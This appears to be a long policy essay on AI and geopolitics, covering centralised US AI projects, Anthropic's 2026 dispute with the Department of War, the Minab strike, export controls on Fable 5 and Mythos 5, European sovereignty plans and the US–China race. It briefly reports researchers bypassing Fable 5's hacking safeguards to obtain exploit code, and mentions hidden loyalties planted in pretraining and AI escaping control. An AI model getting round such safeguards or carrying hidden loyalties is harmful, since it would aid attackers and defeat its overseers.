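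Merging American AI projects into one has advantages. Companies would no longer race one another, and fewer projects might mean fewer chances for someone to build a system that escapes control. A merger would probably also slow progress, which many safety researchers would welcome. The effect on security is harder to predict, because both guards and foreign spies could concentrate on a single project.

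A single project would have no domestic rival able to match its AI or expose its abuses. The government would be its developer, customer and regulator. Anyone who gained control of the project, legally or not, would control all the frontier AI in the West.

Forethought found it very unclear whether centralising AI development would be good or bad overall, but tentatively guessed that it would be bad because of the risks from concentrated power. It recommended working to improve whichever arrangement emerges instead of campaigning for a single project.

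A compromise would be to centralise only pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. One closely monitored project would do all the largest training runs, and the law would bar it from selling anything to the public. Private companies would adapt its models and compete for customers. This would end the domestic race in pre-training without creating a monopoly over AI services. But a hidden loyalty planted during pre-training might then reach every company's products, which is what having several suppliers should prevent.

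Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers how the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI then improved fast enough. *The International AGI Project Series*, which Forethought published in January 2026, examines joint development by several governments. Joint development would make it harder for one leader to take over, provided the other governments could stop the host country from seizing the data centres.

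### Amodei's limits for democracies

Supporters of a democratic lead recognise the danger to some extent. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei compared AI-armed democracies to an immune system, which people need to fight disease but can turn on the body. He warned that AI tools need so few operators that a government could bypass the safeguards that normally keep its army and spies from acting against its own citizens. He added that some democracies are already eroding those safeguards.

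His rule is that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He applied it to four uses:

- **Domestic mass surveillance:** never legitimate.
- **Mass propaganda:** never legitimate.
- **Fully autonomous weapons:** sometimes useful for defending a democracy, but only with great caution and proper safeguards.
- **AI advice on strategy:** also useful, but open to abuse, so it needs close scrutiny.

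Amodei thinks existing American law does too little to limit surveillance. The government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution. Until now nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He would support new civil-liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

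His main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few "fingers on the button" would let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggested giving branches of government other than the executive a direct role in overseeing such weapons. He also wanted AI companies to promise publicly not to stockpile military hardware, turn their products into propaganda, or let individuals use huge amounts of compute without accountability.

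Critics quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* pointed to Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract. The contract is consistent with Amodei's essay, since he favours arming democracies. But it shows that until Congress passes the laws he wants, his proposed limits exist mainly as terms that a company asks its most powerful customer to accept.

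### Anthropic and the Department of War

That customer refused a month later. Most of the facts here come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

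On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

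The Department argues that elected leaders and their appointees must decide how the armed forces fight, and that a commander who relies on Claude needs to know it will work. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative research group, agreed in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

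Anthropic argues that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision, and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. Amodei acknowledged that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The company also gave the court evidence that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Department has installed it, and the government did not rebut that evidence.

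Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws, and the courts reached different results.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
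| Supplier's motive | Must be hostile | Need not be hostile |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The government acted over a contract term |
| Due process | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | A chance to object afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Exclusion from Department systems and contract work stands |

The two courts read the government's motives differently. Judge Lin cited Michael's memorandum, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason for the designation. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The appeals judges pointed out that the Department had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of the company's public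 advocacy on AI safety, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

They also disagreed about what Anthropic could do to a model. Lin found that the limits on military use were purely contractual. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the two-judge majority in Washington, held that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He thought the Department could reasonably worry that a defence system might "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labelled a national-security threat.

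Both rulings stood in late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) predicts that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

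The dispute gives each side of the wider debate some support. Within six months, a judge ruled against the president in a public 59-page opinion, on a matter the president called national security. But the exclusion stayed in force throughout. In April the appeals court had declined to suspend it, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the management of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

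Competition worked in the government's favour. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Hegseth wanted no company to be able to dictate to the military, and having several suppliers prevented that. It also meant that one company's refusal could not keep the military from getting AI without those limits. Anthropic still had some bargaining power, because its technology was unusually good. By April, White House officials were discussing cooperation on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use it.

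The appeals ruling also bears on the safeguards against coups. Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to train models that refuse to help overthrow a government. Under the majority's reasoning, training a model to refuse certain tasks can count as manipulating it. A ban on helping with coups would not conflict with "all lawful uses", since coups are illegal. But plotters rarely admit to staging a coup, so the model would have to judge whether an order was lawful. The Department does not want that kind of uncertainty in a weapon.

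### The state of American democracy

Whether a lead would stay in democratic hands depends partly on how well the leading democracy works. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden rates democracy in nearly every country each year. Its *Democracy Report 2026* finds that the United States has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. The US score on the institute's Liberal Democracy Index fell by 24% during 2025, and its rank dropped from 20th to 51st of 179 countries (*US democracy score drops 24% in a single year*).

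The index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with the limits on a government's power, such as independent courts, an effective legislature and civil liberties. V-Dem asks several experts on each country detailed questions, then uses a statistical model to adjust for some experts being stricter than others. V-Dem put the American fall at 0.18, the largest of any country that year, which implies a drop from about 0.75 to 0.57. The United States remains a democracy on V-Dem's scale, but with weaker restraints on its president.

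The main criticism of such ratings is that they depend on judgement. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that experts may have become more pessimistic though the facts had changed little. They found little worldwide decline in more objective measures, such as how often ruling parties lose elections. V-Dem's researchers replied that they saw little sign of growing pessimism among their experts. The criticism concerns global trends before 2025, so it does not show that the American score is wrong, but it is a reason to put less weight on the exact rank than on events anyone can check, such as whether officials obey court orders.

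V-Dem's figures do not show that AI caused this decline. They matter because the argument for a democratic lead assumes that the leader's institutions will hold. If those institutions can weaken this much in a year without advanced AI, a plan that relies on them to restrain the use of advanced AI needs other protections as well. Allies may not be able to supply them all. According to Democracy Without Borders, V-Dem also lists Britain and Italy among the countries that have newly begun to move towards autocracy.

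### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. An American cruise missile hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. UN and Iranian officials first put the death toll at 168 or more, including over 100 children under 12, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). A UN mission later reported 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

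The American military was using Maven, a Palantir system that combines satellite images with other intelligence and suggests targets. Military Times reports that Maven used Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war.

Press accounts agree that the underlying mistake was in the targeting database, which still listed the school's site as military. The land had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guards base. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a separate system, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's account of an unpublished Pentagon inquiry.

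The accounts differ on how much AI contributed. Bloomberg's sources blamed old data, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI, and said that Maven had recommended the site. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials said that people had probably put the base on a target list long before the war. They thought AI might have prevented the strike by spotting the new walls and separate entrance in satellite images.

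Nobody has shown publicly that an AI system chose the school on its own or that Claude helped select it. Amodei has said he does not know what role Claude had (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, believes a person made the final decision. If so, Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would not have applied.

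Minab is therefore a better example of secrecy than of AI replacing soldiers. In March, 46 Democratic senators and more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon about the strike, and the House members asked whether AI had identified the target. The inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Militaries also kept inquiries secret before they had AI, so the delay does not prove that AI weakens oversight. But legislators cannot set sensible limits on AI targeting without knowing how it went wrong.

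### Replies from supporters of a democratic lead

Supporters answer that authoritarian control would be worse. A would-be dictator in Washington would have to overcome courts, state governments, opposition parties and a free press, while the Chinese Communist Party already rules without these obstacles. Amodei thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome in China. He also fears that a country whose AI builds better AI could get so far ahead that nobody would catch up.

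This is a good reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but a weaker reason to centralise American AI or relax oversight of it, since a president or chief executive could also exploit a runaway advantage. Oversight does sometimes conflict with keeping the lead. Each outside auditor with access to a frontier model is another person foreign spies could target, and each official who must approve an operation may slow it down.

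Other supporters point to competition and elections as safeguards. Several American companies have models of similar strength, so a plotter inside one of them would face rivals with comparable AI who might expose the plot. Voters can also remove a government that abuses its power. Both protections would weaken if AI progress sped up sharply, because one company could move far ahead in a few months, while Americans vote for Congress only every two years. Elections also work only if the loser cannot use force to stay in office, and the need for human soldiers helps prevent that now.

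Spreading AI widely also has dangers. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that can help design a biological weapon, it cannot take them back. Having more developers could also intensify the race to build AI and give inspectors more systems to watch. Amodei ranks attacks by small groups among the main risks of powerful AI, though he worries substantially more about states and companies misusing it to gain power.

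Davidson and colleagues want several institutions to share control of the most powerful models, so that companies, agencies, legislators and auditors can check one another. They do not propose giving everyone these models. Their position is compatible with democracies leading in AI, and Amodei takes a similar view in much of his essay. Davidson and colleagues disagree with someone like Aschenbrenner about whether safety and speed require a single chain of command.

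The case for worrying about concentrated power would be much stronger if armed forces began to use large numbers of autonomous weapons that a few people could command, or if one company's unreleased models moved a year ahead of everyone else's. It would also be stronger if, after the appeals ruling, AI companies dropped their remaining limits on government use and Congress did not replace them.

Supporters of a democratic lead would have a better answer to this argument if Congress wrote limits on AI surveillance into law and required approval from several officials, some of them outside the executive, before autonomous weapons could be used. Publishing the Minab inquiry would show that secrecy has not put military AI beyond democratic oversight. If Anthropic wins the pending appeal and the Department complies, the courts will have restrained the government in a dispute over frontier AI in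 the same year that a war began.

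## What allies and other countries stand to gain or lose

Americans who think their government is misusing AI can sue it or vote it out, but a hospital in Lyon or a power company in Osaka can do neither, although France and Japan are democracies too. If the United States leads on behalf of "democracies", most people in those democracies will be customers of the leader, with no say in what it does. Some governments think this is still the best option available. Others want their own frontier model, or at least a way to manage without American ones.

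### The case for relying on American models

Few countries could pay to train a frontier model alone. The cost of training is the same however few people use the model, while the cost of running it rises with use, so customers abroad help to pay for the training. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the hardware and electricity for a leading training run cost about $0.5 billion in 2025 and will cost $6.6 billion in 2028.

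Most European companies put productivity and performance ahead of full independence, according to a French researcher quoted in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. In May 2026 even Thales, a French defence company, partnered with Google to offer a "sovereign cloud" in Germany. Such choices suggest that American services are good value for each buyer, but a company has little reason to consider the risk to its country. Customers can switch banks if only theirs loses its AI supplier, but if every bank loses the same supplier on the same day, the government has to deal with an emergency.

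Allies also get help defending against cyberattacks. Anthropic gave about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos 5, a model that is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. The organisations worked in energy, water, health and telecommunications, and used the model to find weaknesses before attackers did. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a G7 lunch in June that European use of the best models was in the interest of both Europe and the United States, partly because their financial systems are interconnected.

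### What a supplier can do to its customers

Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries without frontier models must choose between dependency and weakness. If a country adopts American or Chinese systems, the supplier's government could copy its data, degrade or end the service, or demand better terms of trade. The developer also decides which values to build into the model, and those decisions affect every application that runs on it. A country that limits its use of foreign AI avoids these dangers but may fall behind in productivity, science and military power.

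Competition reduces some of the risk, because none of the American companies can charge whatever it likes as long as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all want foreign customers. But a customer who switches from one American company to another is still exposed to orders from the US government. Public services are especially exposed, because citizens cannot switch to another tax office if theirs depends on a foreign model.

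### The June 2026 cut-off

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of partners could use it for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

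On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company failed to comply.

A "foreign person" was anyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful resident, or any organisation incorporated abroad. The order therefore applied equally to a British nurse, a Chinese intelligence officer and Anthropic's own foreign engineers in California. Americans could still legally use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

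Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

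#### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal provisions behind the letter. One is a regulation against military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second provision before.

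The weak point is whether remote use of a model counts as an "export". When someone in Paris uses Fable, they send a question to Anthropic's computers and get an answer back, but the model's weights stay where they are. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It can also treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but it said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release.

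Its best reply would be that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. The Harvard essay counters with an older example: engineers can sometimes recover source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it. The legal doubt is little comfort to allies, because even an order that a court later overturns can keep a model offline for weeks.

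#### How it ended

Anthropic worked with officials on a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable's users regained access the next day.

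American organisations regained access to Mythos first. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the US government to restore it to foreign partners, so some people defending water and power systems in allied countries waited longer for Mythos than the public waited for Fable. Anthropic also promised the US government early access to future models, staff to help test them and computing power for joint research, but made no comparable promise to allied governments.

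#### The official defence

Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He said such letters did not require the review by other departments that licences normally get. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) quotes an unnamed senior official blaming the company's "recklessness". A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything. CEPA, a Washington research group, reports that the White House called the ban "a last resort".

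There is a reasonable argument for acting fast, because withdrawing a model after a hostile intelligence service has used it to break into a power grid will not undo the damage. But that does not explain why Japanese hospitals had to lose access too. Anthropic tested weaker models already on sale, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws. On this evidence, Beijing could still get what the Amazon researchers had obtained, despite the order. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which has the most to gain from it, although the company says government testers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

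In a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether other public models had the capability that worried the department, and what standard it would apply to the next model. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not bring new models to the government voluntarily.

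### How allies reacted

The G7 leaders met in France three days after the order. President Emmanuel Macron warned that nobody would buy American AI if they feared Washington could shut it off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *Macron says he expects progress on broadening access to Anthropic's Mythos*. Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, shared his concern. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries or companies access to advanced American models, but reached no agreement. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported uncertainty about an American programme of the same name, which gives companies early access to new models.

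The European Commission said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. The order did not discriminate among foreigners, which alarmed allies because it treated British and French users no better than Russian ones, despite decades of alliance.

Britain soon had another reason to worry. Its AI Security Institute regularly tests American models before release, under voluntary agreements with the developers. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until American officials had tested them and taken steps to secure American systems, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1. The administration dropped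 the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the *Telegraph*.

Both episodes ended quickly, and supporters of American leadership can fairly say that pressure from allies, companies and Congress may have helped. The restrictions were also minor compared with what Washington could do in a serious dispute over trade or territory. But the allies learned that their access depends on decisions they cannot predict, made by officials who have no duty to consult them.

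### European plans for independence

A week before the cut-off, the European Commission had presented plans for "technological sovereignty". It proposed laws to strengthen Europe's cloud, AI and chip industries, along with large public investment in computing centres. The June order brought these plans support from across the political spectrum. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, called on Europe to avoid "vassalisation", according to 24 Chasa's *Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*. He wanted a law favouring European technology in public purchasing, and priority access to low-carbon electricity for European companies.

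Researchers disagree about whether Europe should build its own frontier models. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin thinks it must, because American models can disappear at any time for unclear reasons. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot compete with models like Mythos. He thinks it should instead secure access by contract in return for investment in data centres, and back those contracts with credible trade threats.

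Röttger's plan is cheaper, but an ordinary contract would not have helped in June, because Anthropic had to obey the order whatever it had promised its customers. The promise would have to come from the American government, perhaps in a treaty requiring it to give notice and consult before cutting off access. Even then, Europe would need something to threaten in return. It has some leverage because American developers count on its large market to help pay for training, and because it is home to ASML, which makes the machines used to manufacture chips.

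Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes a more cooperative approach. Congress would create an agency to review the security of frontier models, with powers to order limited remedies short of a worldwide shutdown. The United States and its allies would work towards recognising one another's reviews. Allies would know what procedure to expect, though they would still depend on Washington to follow it.

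Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, suggested persuading Anthropic to move to Europe, which The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* dismisses as unrealistic. European companies could more easily run Chinese open-weight models on their own machines. The Decoder calls this another form of dependence, but it is milder because nobody in Beijing can switch off a copy that a German company has already downloaded. A Chinese developer could still stop publishing new versions.

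### A blueprint for a shared frontier model

The most detailed plan for an independent alternative, proposed by Abecassis and colleagues in November 2025, is for "AI bridge powers" to build frontier models together. These are countries with significant talent, data and computing power but too little of each to stay at the frontier alone. The plan does not list members or require them to be democracies. The 29 researchers and policy specialists behind it were led from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative and include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in AI.

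They compare four ways for such a country to get advanced AI:

| Strategy | How close to the frontier | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy access to closed foreign models | Several months behind | Supplier can deny service | Low at first |
| Use open-weight models | More than six months behind | Some foreign dependence remains | Low |
| Support a national company | Behind | Partial; may need foreign owners | High for each country |
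| Join a multinational partnership | Competitive | Strong, through shared control | Shared |

The comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets three existing options, whose faults are known, against an untried plan. The case for the plan depends on whether its members could pool enough computing power, talent and money.

#### Computing power and talent

In October 2025 the United States had AI computing power equal to about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to the data that Abecassis and colleagues use. China had 231,000, and the other six G7 countries together had 79,000, about 7% of the American total. Abecassis and colleagues argue that the European Union's planned "gigafactories", five centres with more than 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027, could support frontier development if governments coordinated them with other public computers. They also point to DeepSeek and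 Mistral, which came near the frontier while spending less.

The partnership's researchers would work at a few core sites, because they work best in large groups, and the partnership would also use computers in other member countries. Governments could contribute money, chips, data or staff and receive rights to the models in proportion to what they gave. Appointed managers would make daily decisions so that members did not have to agree on everything.

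The paper found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar either came from countries other than the United States and China or worked in one. This shows that many leading researchers have ties to bridge powers, but not that those abroad would return. Citation counts also favor older academic work, whereas a frontier developer needs hundreds of engineers who have recently trained very large models. Most of those engineers already have well-paid jobs at American or Chinese companies.

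#### Whether the partnership could pay for it

The cost of a leading computing cluster is projected to grow from $3 billion in 2025 to $20.6 billion in 2028. A group of rich countries could clearly afford that. Ten countries sharing the 2028 cost equally would pay about $2 billion each. For the European Union, with an economy of roughly $20 trillion, the whole cluster would cost about 0.1% of one year's output.

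Keeping up would cost far more, because a developer needs many experiments, several training runs and new chips every year or two. American companies expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, equal to about 1.5% of the EU's annual output. That total overstates the cost of frontier research because much of the infrastructure serves customers, but the cost of a single cluster understates it. The paper's figures may also be too low. It estimates $1.1 billion for a leading training run in 2026, whereas Amodei predicted in 2024 that such runs would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

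American companies recover part of their spending from customers, but the partnership would depend on taxpayers until its models attracted buyers. Governments might lose patience if the first models were mediocre. Airbus, which Abecassis and colleagues cite as a precedent, began in 1970 and did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. They acknowledge that a partnership on AI would have to move much faster than earlier joint projects.

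Several rich countries together could probably afford one attempt at a frontier model, but it is much less certain that they would pay to stay at the frontier for a decade. The attempt would still leave them with trained engineers, data and computers. It would also add another competitor to the race, which could increase the pressure to cut corners unless the partnership kept its promised emphasis on reliable AI.

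#### The dependence that would remain

Even a successful partnership would at first train its models on American chips. Washington could refuse to sell it more, as several allies were reminded in 2025 when Biden's short-lived Diffusion Rule set limits on chip sales by country. But Washington could not take back chips already in a European data centre, so the members would have months or years to negotiate or find substitutes.

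### Whether partial independence is enough

Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy argues that sovereignty means being able to use critical technology during a geopolitical conflict, and doesn't require making everything at home. A government could meet that standard without matching the best American model if it kept a good open-weight model on domestic computers and practised switching essential services to it.

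Such a reserve would handle much ordinary work. A tax office can probably sort letters with a year-old model, and in June Anthropic's customers could switch to its older models immediately. A wider ban would have been harder to cope with, because many organisations have no computers of their own to run a substitute on. For this purpose, enough data centres and electricity at home may matter more than a European frontier model. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen says Europe lacks both.

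Cyber defence is different because if attackers use the best model in the world, defenders with a model six months older may miss flaws that the attackers find. The same could be true of military planning. Partial independence is therefore enough to keep a country running during a dispute with its supplier, but not to guarantee its security against an opponent with frontier AI. The size of this disadvantage depends on whether open models stay close to the frontier, and Abecassis and colleagues expect governments to stop companies from publishing the most dangerous ones.

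Countries can also combine strategies. South Korea, for instance, could buy American models for most uses, keep an open model in reserve and contribute to a joint project. Its memory chips would give it some influence in Washington. A poorer country without a chip industry would have fewer ways to bargain and might never be admitted to either the American coalition or the partnership of bridge powers.

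### The countries outside the coalition

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, an essay for the Toda Peace Institute, Ryan (2026) objects to Amodei's proposed coalition because AI's risks would fall on everyone. A biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people under any form of government. Countries with weak health systems and poorly defended networks may suffer most, yet Amodei mentions them in his June essay only as possible recipients of benefits.

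Ryan argues that rules for dangerous AI need verification and legitimacy, which a closed coalition would struggle to provide. Inspectors must be able to look where the danger is, which may be in a rival country, and governments are more likely to obey rules they helped to write. He prefers the model of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which included rivals from the start. He wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification, with the most exposed countries at the centre. He also wants a body broader than any one coalition to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

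The nuclear example only partly supports Ryan. The treaty has nearly universal membership, but it recognised five countries as nuclear powers and barred other members from having nuclear weapons. Its history suggests that many countries will accept unequal rules if they get something in return. It also suggests that leading powers join when they can keep their advantage, which is close to what Amodei proposes. Ryan himself recalls that ten years of work on verifying the ban on biological weapons collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

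His objection applies more strongly to the coalition's name. India is the largest country that calls itself a democracy, but the V-Dem Institute has for years classed it as an electoral autocracy. Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on AI supply chains, includes Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies by any usual definition. If Washington chooses members for their money, minerals or chips, outsiders will reasonably see the coalition as an American alliance rather than a union of free countries.

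China has tried to win support from those outsiders. In October 2023 Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which said that all countries had an equal right to develop AI and opposed exclusive groups. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure. More than 140 countries, including the United States, sponsored it. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China offered Shanghai as its headquarters. By contrast, Michael Kratsios of the Trump administration told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

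Support for China's resolution does not mean that its sponsors prefer Chinese leadership. The resolution was non-binding, and four months earlier the General Assembly had adopted an American resolution on safe AI that China also sponsored. A right to develop AI is also of little use to a country without chips, electricity and trained people. China would show its intentions more convincingly if it guaranteed poorer countries lasting access to its best models and gave them a real vote in the new organisation, including on rules that Chinese companies disliked.

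## Whether China is racing and whether the two states can agree

If Beijing is determined to build superintelligence first, American restraint could let it do so. If not, American companies may be racing mainly against one another, and the US government could frighten China into joining the race.

China plainly competes in AI: it wants better AI than its rivals, or wider use of it, much as countries compete in cars or aircraft. The dispute is about whether it is also racing to superintelligence. A country that is racing tries to build superintelligence first and gives up other things to get there sooner, such as money, caution or the everyday use of its chips.

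### The argument that the race is a fiction

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, challenges the narrative that the United States and China are racing to advanced AI and that the winner will gain lasting dominance. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that this narrative is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

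A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, but the stronger claims of an AI race with China come almost entirely from the West and do not match how people in China discuss AI. Many of those who make these claims benefit from them through investments or looser regulation. According to a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts those companies' pursuit of superintelligence with China's long-term development goals.

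Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the claim that China is racing to build superintelligence a dangerous fiction because it could come true. If Washington started a crash programme in the belief that Beijing had one, Chinese officials who had thought superintelligence far-fetched might conclude from the enormous US spending and the chip restrictions that the Americans knew something they didn't. They might then start their own programme, and once American intelligence discovered it, the original claim would look correct.

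So far there is little direct evidence of this. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the research organisation New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant said the Plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. This is one person's remark, but it describes the mechanism that Ó hÉigeartaigh fears.

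China's ambition to lead in AI is real and predates American efforts to hold it back. In 2017, five years before the first broad American chip controls, the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan does not show that Beijing wanted superintelligence.

### Who told the story

In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors published *When the chips are down*, a study of how technology companies have used the race narrative. They trace the narrative from 2017 onwards and look at who told it, what policies those people wanted and how their ideas reached the government. One of the four wrote an account of the findings for Transformer, which another of them edits.

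In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI warned a House subcommittee that China was outspending the United States on military AI, and his company won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022.

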